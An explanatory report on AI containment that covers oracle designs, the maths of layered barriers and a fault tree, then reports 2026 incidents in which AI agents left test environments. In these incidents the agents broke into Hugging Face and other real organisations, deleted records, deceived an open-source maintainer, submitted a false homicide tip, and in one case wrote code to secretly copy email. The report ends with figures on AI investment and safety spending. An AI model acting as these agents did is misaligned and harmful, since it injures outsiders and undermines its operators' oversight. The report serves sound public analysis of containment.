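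*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a paper about confined systems that only answer questions, says designers should assume that at least one of the answers the system could give would eventually lead to its release. In informal games where one person played the confined system and tried to persuade another to let it out, the persuader succeeded surprisingly often. One of the paper's proposed designs shuts the system down before anyone reads its answer, so that it has nothing to gain from manipulating the reader. This recovers some usefulness, but safety now depends on the system's goals. If its goals extended past the shutdown, it would again have a motive to manipulate the reader.

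Honest advice from an AI system can also help an attacker. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure. Without advice, each can expect half of the treasure. If an AI system tells only the defender where it is, the defender can expect three-quarters, but if the system tells both, each can again expect half. In some other games, revealing only part of the information helps the defender without helping the attacker, so choosing carefully what to release can sometimes reduce the trade-off.

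Chalmers argued that a serious attempt to seal off an AI system would also have to keep knowledge about people from getting in, because a system that knows a lot about people can work out how to influence them. Developers give up this protection from the start when they train frontier models on enormous amounts of human writing.

### Barriers in layers

Because a useful system needs some channel to the outside, engineers must combine several imperfect barriers. Suppose there are three barriers, each of which fails 1 per cent of the time, and the system escapes only if all three fail at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of an escape is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

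But one mistake can disable every barrier at once, for instance if the same employee sets up all three from the same faulty instructions. If s is the chance of such a shared failure, p the chance that each barrier fails on its own, and n the number of barriers, the chance of an escape is

s + (1 − s) × pⁿ.

With s at 0.1 per cent and three barriers, the probability of an escape is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about one in a thousand. That is about a thousand times higher than it would be without the shared cause.

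| Barriers, each failing 1% of the time | Chance of escape if failures are independent | Chance of escape with a 0.1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a fourth barrier would barely reduce the risk here, while halving the chance of the shared failure would nearly halve it. A developer in this position should make the existing barriers more different from each other rather than adding more, perhaps by having separate teams build and check them.

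The chance of an escape also grows with the number of tests. If a developer runs 1,000 separate tests and each has a one-in-a-million chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape is about 0.1 per cent. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance, it is about 63 per cent.

Multiplying failure probabilities works better for valves and pumps than for AI, because a capable AI system might look for weaknesses in each barrier. A barrier that stops 99 out of 100 weak models could fail against every strong one. A system skilled enough to get past the first barrier is also more likely to get past the second, so its skill is a shared cause of failure. Estimates made by multiplying small probabilities therefore become less trustworthy as systems become more capable.

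### Containment among the barriers to catastrophe

Barrett and Baum's fault tree has six conditions. Three concern whether an AI system gains overwhelming power over humanity, and three concern whether it uses that power to cause a catastrophe. Containment failure belongs to the first group, so safe goals could still prevent a catastrophe if containment fails.

Barrett and Baum use "containment" for both limits built into the AI system, which they call confinement, and outside measures, such as other AI systems that keep it in check. They count containment as failed only when the AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. The agents that left their test environments in 2026 broke containment in the ordinary sense of the word, but not by this standard.

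The tree has two branches beneath this condition. In one, the limits on an AI system's self-improvement fail, and in the other, the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. Barrett and Baum first join the two with "or", then restate the point with "and". If each safeguard independently fails 10 per cent of the time, both fail 1 per cent of the time, but at least one fails 19 per cent of the time. "And" fits the rest of their account better, since a system that never gets past the limits on self-improvement never becomes a superintelligence that needs containing.

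Superintelligence containment can fail because the developer uses none or because the system escapes. A legal requirement mainly addresses the first problem. If three projects in ten used no containment, which counts as certain failure, and the others failed 1 per cent of the time, the average failure rate would be 30.7 per cent. Making the existing containment ten times better would reduce that only to about 30.1 per cent, while a law that brought every project up to the existing standard would reduce it to 1 per cent. Barrett and Baum include a similar measure in their model, review boards that could require projects to have some form of containment.

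Shared causes also affect the whole tree. A developer in a hurry may neglect both containment and the system's goals, so two defences that look separate on the diagram fail together. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities as if they were independent will underestimate the risk.

### A guarantee or a standard of engineering

"Escape-proof" could mean that no system will ever get out, whatever it is capable of. Nobody can honestly guarantee this for a superintelligence whose answers people use. It could also work like "waterproof" on a watch, which means the watch will survive down to a stated depth. A containment standard of this kind would name the systems it covers and the failure rate it tolerates. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly says that keeping a highly intelligent system in a box may be infeasible, but that the same methods may still be useful for more limited systems.

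A stated failure rate needs evidence. If a set of barriers gets through n independent trials without a failure, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Supporting a claim of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a claim of one in a million takes about three million. The results apply only to systems like the ones tested, so a developer would need fresh evidence before relying on the old figure for a new model that is better at finding weaknesses. For a superintelligence, developers could not gather that evidence by direct trial without taking the risk that the standard is meant to limit.

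## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026

In 2026, developers learned by accident how current AI systems behave when a barrier fails. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acted outside the environments or limits their operators had set, mostly during tests.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off their usual restrictions and was running them as agents in a sealed environment. Gold (2026) reported OpenAI's account for CNN in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*. OpenAI said the agents got out with no human direction and broke into Hugging Face's live servers to take what they needed to pass the test.

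People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the agent first tried to leave its test environment around 9 July, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it, reported it to law enforcement and on 16 July published an account that blamed an autonomous AI agent without saying whose. OpenAI realised that the agent was its own only after that account was published. The two companies first spoke about the break-in around 20 July, and OpenAI went public the next day. Its spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any.

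Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later reconstructed what the agents had done. According to The White Rabbit Report's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems.

OpenAI's agents had contact with Hugging Face before July. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that they had taken over two users' accounts and probed the company's site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed the evidence saw no sign that the May effort had succeeded. OpenAI had already disclosed part of that effort in August. Outsiders have also linked its agents to activity at a dormant German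 wiki and at RubyGems, a software repository. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after third parties had made them public.

### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). In each case, a Claude model reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. Irregular, a private testing firm, had supplied the environment and misconfigured it. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, so it was reasonable at first for them to treat the real systems as part of the exercise.

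The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, identified them as real and continued. Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Opus 4.7 downloaded a business's user data and deleted records, and that outside systems installed harmful software that Mythos 5 had published. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information.

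Irregular had also tested OpenAI's models, and on 4 August OpenAI disclosed the same type of failure in those tests. The same day, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two independent testers had found further cases from July.

In May, a Google Gemini model reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment and broke into the systems of three companies, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* The incident was public by late September, when BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* mentioned Google's testing among the reasons to doubt existing safeguards. Meta disclosed in August that a configuration error in an external test had given one of its systems internet access, according to The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models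 Test the Limits of Control*. When LawAI, a legal research institute, held a public discussion of these failures on 24 August, it listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute among the organizations that had announced one.

### Agents on ordinary tasks

Those agents all had instructions to hack something, but an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government site in June without any such instructions. Its task was to research medical spending, as part of training OpenAI's models to answer questions about health data and public spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregated statistics on the country's public health insurance, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).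 OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The break-in happened on 18 June, US time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, and on 10 September emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there opened the email almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

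On 9 October, the Philadelphia police announced that an Anthropic model had sent false information about an unsolved homicide to a public tip site on 18 July. Anthropic had been running an automated test on randomly selected websites. It discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The site had treated the tip as spam, so no investigator acted on it. In this case, the model was allowed on the open internet. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* adds that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything with destructive consequences, but did not expressly prohibit filling in forms.

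On 20 October about 40 agents run by Trajectory Labs, a research company, searched for confidential information on the live website of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. Trajectory had deliberately given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. A rule that bound only frontier developers would not have covered this experiment, because Trajectory was not one. In the mildest of the late cases, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote code meant to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider but never ran it.

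### The British test

The only one of these incidents with a published rate happened in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents live internet access, as a real attacker would have, and switched off safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes this design. The agents went beyond their task, but they did not escape a closed environment, because the institute had already given them internet access.

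In 10 of the 122 runs, about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a widely available open-source project and deceived its maintainer, who refused the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published its account on 4 August.

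The runs behind the 8 per cent figure were not independent, because some agents picked up accounts that others had left behind. Even if they had been independent draws from one population, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 4.5 and 14 per cent. The figure also averages very different models. Five of the seven took no unsanctioned action. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in at most two runs, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other eight or nine runs. If the runs had been split evenly, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have misbehaved in roughly half of its own. An uneven split could put its rate well below that.

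The institute asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The institute is still unsure to what extent the agent believed it was acting in a fictional scenario.

### How long disclosure took

| Who ran the agents, and who was affected | Event | First public account | Delay from the start |
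|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI; Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 5 days, 10 days |
| UK institute; open-source developers and others | 25–28 July | 4 August | 10 days |
| Trajectory Labs; Epoch AI | 20 October | By 16 November | At most 27 days |
| Anthropic; Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days |
| OpenAI; Services Australia | 18 June | 23 September | 97 days |
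| Anthropic; three organisations | April–July | 30 July | Up to about 4 months |
| Google; three companies | May | By late September | About 4 months |

Manifold Security, which sells AI security, collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), and under a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

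Where the dates are known, the companies took longer to find the incident than to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the police. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to document the Medicare break-in and another four to send its email. A law that required a report within days of discovery would have shortened only the reporting delay.

It is harder to say whether incidents are becoming more common. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks reported losses of control, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. That is about 340 in a month, whereas Manifold found 59 in fifteen months, so the two are clearly counting different things. Companies had also begun searching their old records after the Hugging Face disclosure, which would turn up more cases even if incidents were no more frequent.

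### Too powerful to hold, or badly held

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees the year's events as "significant loss of control". In a November speech he stressed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, cited the same break-in when he renewed his call for an international ban. On this view, current systems are already too capable for their containment, and each new model will widen the gap.

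In her Lawfare essay *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) blames OpenAI for disabling its own safeguards, building the environment badly and exposing an outsider to harm. She says its public statement then presented the failure as a sign of how capable its models were, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Klonick doesn't think OpenAI staged anything. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for warnings that accept an industry's grandest claims and so help to advertise it. Security specialists had already criticized the engineering, including Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

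Klonick worries about how legislators will respond to the story. Two House members proposed a kill switch the day after OpenAI's announcement. That is the natural remedy if the problem is a machine too powerful to contain, but it would not help if the problem is a careless company. Bad rules also tend to stay in force, as the ones behind cookie notices on websites have. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties.

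Klonick published on 29 July, one day before Anthropic's disclosure, and much of what followed supports her. Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported configuration errors. The Hugging Face break-in is also a reason not to rely on a kill switch, since it was over before OpenAI knew whose agent was responsible. There is less support for the suggestion that companies gain from such stories, because a company that saw a rogue agent as good publicity would be unlikely to wait three months and then write to a public inbox. That doesn't refute Klonick, who objects to how OpenAI told the story once it had to.

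Her account explains how the agents could get out, but it says little about why they attacked anyone. An accidental internet connection would not cause an ordinary program to break into a company. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) addresses both the escape and the attack. It calls the episode a major security failure that OpenAI turned into publicity, and also an example of current models' general tendency to do what people ask in ways that nobody expected or wanted. The Medicare case fits that description well, since its agent was only supposed to look up spending figures.

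The two sides are closer on containment than on anything else. Klonick concedes that the safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication. Containment audits and security standards for internal tests would make up much of a containment requirement. Someone who accepts her whole argument could support such a requirement without believing that any model is close to superintelligence.

### What a misconfigured environment shows about a well-built one

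The chance of an incident of this kind is the chance that a run offers a route out of the environment, multiplied by the chance that the agent then uses it to harm outsiders. The British institute supplied the route itself, so its result estimates only the second chance, at about 8 per cent for that mixture of models and that task. Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, which puts the overall chance at about one in 47,000, counting each incident as one run.

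Combining the two gives a rough estimate of a. If Anthropic's models had also used a route 8 per cent of the time, about one run in 4,000 would have offered one. This is only an illustration, because the models and tasks differed, and Anthropic's fourth case suggests that three may be an undercount. Still, it shows why a low incident rate is weak evidence of good conduct. Most of Anthropic's runs may have gone well only because the environment was closed.

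So the misconfigured tests give some evidence about b and about how often developers manage to build a barrier properly, but almost none about how strong a properly built barrier would be. Several of the richest companies in the field got it wrong within a few months. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same type of failure in environments from the same supplier, and shared causes of this kind make layered barriers fail together. An inspector who checked the environment before each test might have caught these errors, so a containment requirement could plausibly lower a.

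The AI Security Institute paused only its highest-risk tests. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs its tests, and it was able to resume most of the paused ones, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The Hugging Face incident is the difficult case, because OpenAI describes agents that got past a barrier rather than finding it open. If OpenAI's account is right, the chance of escape depends partly on the agent's skill and will rise with each generation unless the barriers improve too. If Klonick's experts are right, the barrier was poor from the start and the case belongs with the misconfigurations. Either way, the incident involved one environment at one company, and it cannot show that the best available barrier would fail.

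### From these agents to a superintelligence

Any barrier that failed against the agents of 2026 would presumably fail against a superintelligence, which could do whatever they did. The same reasoning can't be used to predict whether the barriers that held would stop a superintelligence.

Future models' behaviour is harder to predict than their abilities. In Anthropic's three cases, only the newest model stopped, which is some reason to hope that better models will recognise real targets and leave them alone. But three models with one incident each are far too few to establish a trend, and in the British test Mythos 5 behaved worst of the seven, although it was newer than Opus 4.7. Some of the harm came from confusion about whether the targets were real. A superintelligence would probably make fewer such mistakes, but that would help only if it also left alone the targets it recognised as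 real.

The damage so far has been modest. Anthropic said this about its own cases in October, but warned that the same behaviour could do far more harm as models grow stronger. The record also contains only incidents that somebody found, often weeks later and sometimes through an outsider. A system better at hiding its actions would leave fewer traces, so the known cases may underrepresent the most capable agents.

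In an August interview with Mother Jones, Stephen Casper, who studies AI safety at the Harvard Kennedy School, compared the incidents to animals leaving their cages but staying inside the zoo. He fears that a model will next steal its own code and copy itself onto other people's servers, where the proposed kill switches could not reach it. He thought this might be only months away and said he didn't really know what policy could deal with it.

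## How much private money goes into frontier AI

The developers whose agents left their test environments in 2026 are at the centre of an investment boom. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips. Only part of that pays for frontier models, and a smaller part for the training and testing that a containment requirement would cover. Adding figures such as Nvidia's sales or Anthropic's market value would make the total meaningless, because these figures measure different things and often count the same dollar more than once.

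### What the figures measure

Capital expenditure is money that a company spends on assets it will use for years, here mainly data centres and chips.

Funds raised are what investors have paid into a company, which may not have spent them yet. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The next day the shares opened at $111.50, which raised the valuation above $2 trillion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). That half-trillion-dollar increase brought the company no additional money.

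A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 gives a run rate of about $46 billion, but its revenue for the whole first half was only $16.3 billion. Because the company is growing so fast, its run rate is far above any revenue it has booked.

Planned compute spending is what a company expects to pay for computing power, sometimes over ten years. It can include contracts the company may cancel and capacity that has not been built.

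### How the same dollar appears several times

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, reported revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Sales to hyperscale customers, which operate the largest data centres, made up $60.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. When Microsoft buys a chip from Nvidia, the price is revenue for Nvidia and capital expenditure for Microsoft. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $210 billion in their latest quarter. Adding Nvidia's revenue gives $326 billion, but as much as $60 billion of that would be counted twice. The exact overlap is unknown because the quarters end a few weeks apart and Nvidia's hyperscale customers may include other companies.

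If Microsoft then rents the chip to Anthropic, the chip's cost appears a third time, spread over several years, in Anthropic's computing bill. Anthropic's suppliers own most of the machines it uses, so its own capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, although it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026).

Some of those suppliers also invest in Anthropic. The Tech Portal reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC together bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and may add up to $20 billion, and that Google has committed up to $40 billion. It also reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5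 billion with Google. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* adds that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models and compete with them.

Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a developer. The developer pays the $1 billion to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company spends it on Nvidia chips. The same $1 billion now appears as the developer's funds raised and computing cost, the cloud company's revenue and capital expenditure, and Nvidia's revenue. Adding these up would give $5 billion of activity. The chips are real and somebody will use them, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

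The table therefore has no total. Its figures are the latest available in early December 2026.

| Kind of figure | Company | Amount | Period or date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta | About $410 billion | 2025 | Company results, added up by the press |
| Capital expenditure, planned | The same four | $720–740 billion | 2026, as forecast in October | Company forecasts |
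| Revenue | Nvidia | $115.8 billion | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Company results |
| Revenue | Anthropic | $16.96 billion | July–September 2026 | Amended prospectus |
| Revenue | OpenAI | $13.07 billion | 2025 | Audited accounts that a journalist obtained |
| Funds raised | OpenAI | $122 billion | March 2026 | Press reports |
| Share sales | Anthropic | $107.3 billion | November 2026 | Public offering and private sale |
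| Valuation | OpenAI | $852 billion | March 2026 | Price in that funding round |
| Valuation | Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion | 18 November 2026 | Offer price, all potential shares |
| Planned purchases and leases | Anthropic | About $895 billion | Filing of 2 November 2026 | Amended prospectus |
| Planned compute spending | OpenAI | About $856 billion | To 2030 | Financial Times report, September 2026 |

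### Capital expenditure in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, 76 to 80 per cent more than in 2025, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). After their first-quarter results, the planned total was about $725 billion. Amazon later raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its range to $135 billion and kept the top at $145 billion, while Microsoft cut its forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

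Counts of what the companies have already spent differ slightly. Fitzgerald puts third-quarter spending at just over $210 billion. A Financial Times count, cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, puts it at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Most of the difference comes from Amazon, where Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. For the first nine months, he counts more than $515 billion, while the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* gives $496.7 billion for property and equipment. By both counts, spending has nearly doubled in a year.

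Capital expenditure also leaves out some data-centre construction. Meta owns 20 per cent of projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are funding most of the construction, so most of its cost will not appear in Meta's capital expenditure.

The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely unless the industry slows down. Alphabet alone has committed to buy $924 billion of capacity, equipment and energy, and has another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have not started. Adding these figures to its yearly forecasts would count some money twice, because much of the committed spending will appear in later years' capital expenditure.

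### The developers' own accounts

Until October 2026, outsiders knew the finances of the independent frontier developers mainly from leaks and company statements. That month Anthropic filed a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US securities regulator. A prospectus must include audited annual accounts, but figures for part of a year are normally unaudited.

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, then reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It still had operating losses of $8.06 billion in 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

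The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half is misleading because $72.4 billion of it comes from a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed these investors. Accounting rules required it to record that increase as a loss, although no cash left the company.

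Press totals for Anthropic's computing contracts range from just over $500 billion to $807 billion, partly because reporters included different contracts. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts and says Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of it. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, cite a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which includes a SpaceX deal that Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November gives the highest figure, about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of it within 12 months.

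Anthropic's public share sale in November came to $81.3 billion, passing SpaceX's $75 billion sale in June as the largest ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic may not receive all of it, because the prospectus also allows existing shareholders to sell in the offering, and the company gets nothing from their shares.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus and has put off its listing until 2027. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The accounts record revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. OpenAI's last completed funding round, in March 2026, raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), an unsigned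 website. The $856 billion compute plan in the table is less certain than Anthropic's commitments because it comes from a newspaper report, not a filing.

### How much pays for work toward superintelligence

The four big companies have not publicly linked most of their spending to superintelligence. Fitzgerald found no mention of the word in Amazon's or Google's third-quarter earnings calls. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and the rest to other operations such as shops and warehouses. The cloud business also hosts ordinary websites, databases and company software.

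Some companies name superintelligence as their aim. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, but its spending of $135–145 billion also covers its social networks, its advertising and its Muse models, which Meta describes as "very compute-intensive to run". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was turning its attention to superintelligence, but OpenAI also has to pay for running ChatGPT. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has said that a safe superintelligence will be its only product, so all of its money counts as spending on superintelligence. Press reports in April 2025 put its latest funding at $2 billion, which is less than the four big companies' capital expenditure now comes to in a day.

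A company can also work toward superintelligence without using the word. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this.

How developers divide their computing power is a better guide to their priorities than their stated goals. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27 per cent of its computing bill on serving paying customers and at most another 7 per cent on free access to its models, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The equivalent share was about 52 per cent a year earlier, so it rose even as sales soared.

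Tom's Hardware calculated the research share by subtraction, because Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides that pool. The share also combines activities that matter differently for containment. Internal use includes both an engineer using a finished model to write a sales tool and a model helping to train its successor.

In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. Epoch also estimated the cost of training each released model, and concluded that final training runs took only a minority of the research money and that most of it went to experiments, unreleased models and other research. A containment rule limited to released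 models would miss that work.

In 2025, OpenAI's total costs were about $34 billion and Anthropic's about $12.7 billion (its revenue plus its operating loss). The combined total, about $47 billion, was equal to 11 per cent of the four big companies' capital expenditure that year. Even if both developers had spent all of it on superintelligence, that would not explain most of the capital expenditure. But the comparison leaves out the laboratories inside Google and Meta, and cloud companies buying chips in 2025 expected to rent them to customers for years.

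The division between serving customers and training models can also change quickly, because many chips can do either. A company could take a data centre built to answer office workers' questions and use it for a month to train a frontier model, so the original purpose of the spending is a poor guide to what the data centre does later.

### Russell's $10 trillion

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told AP in December 2026 that companies were on a "$10 trillion mission to create superintelligence". AP does not explain whether he meant money already spent, money promised or the profit companies hope to make.

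The $10 trillion figure is too large to be money already spent. Fitzgerald puts the four big companies' capital expenditure over their entire history at a little over $2 trillion, including years when almost none of it was related to AI. If they spend $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in every later year, their total from the start of 2025 would not reach $10 trillion until late 2035.

Promised money also falls short of $10 trillion. The four companies' 2026 spending, Alphabet's future obligations, Anthropic's commitments and OpenAI's reported plan add up to about $3.6 trillion, and that counts Anthropic's contracts with Google twice. Russell probably did not mean the $10 trillion as the value of success, because in *Human Compatible* (2019) he put the value of human-level AI at about $13,500 trillion. Read most charitably, the figure is a forecast of total investment over a decade or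 more. It has no stated period or method, so it is not a useful measure of what companies are spending now.

### Spending on safety

Published figures for safety work are much smaller, and they also measure different things:

- In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million, then about $125 million, for the task force that became the AI Security Institute. This was start-up money and not a yearly budget.
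- In March 2024 the United States Congress allowed up to $10 million for the country's new AI Safety Institute. This was the legal limit in a spending act.
- In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, said it expected to give about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. This was a plan for one round of grants, and other funders also support the field.

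The public and charitable figures together come to about $175 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $33 million a day on computing power for training, research and internal use, which adds up to the same amount in less than six days. Anthropic's spending is a better comparison than the four big companies' capital expenditure, which includes warehouses. But the public and charitable figures are older, and current budgets may be larger.

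The biggest unknown is how much developers spend on their own safety research. Anthropic's $5.93 billion includes computing for any such research, but outsiders can't tell how much. A 1 per cent share would be $59 million in six months, about a third of the three sums combined, while a 10 per cent share would be $593 million, more than three times the combined sums. Anyone who reports a ratio of AI spending to safety spending has to guess this share, and the guess can change the ratio tenfold.

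The ratio also depends on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so a developer could count the cost as safety or product development. A study of whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test is more clearly safety work, but it might need only a few researchers and a modest amount of computing power. A public institute needs enough money to hire specialists and rent the computing power to test frontier models, and $10 million would not pay for much of either. Safety work can still be adequate without costing as much as data centres.

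### Whether the spending is a bubble

A bubble forms when investors pay far more for an asset than its future income can justify, often because they expect someone else to pay even more. People who see a bubble in AI point first to cash flow. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and the software company Oracle took in $542.9 billion from their operations and spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over after capital expenditure.

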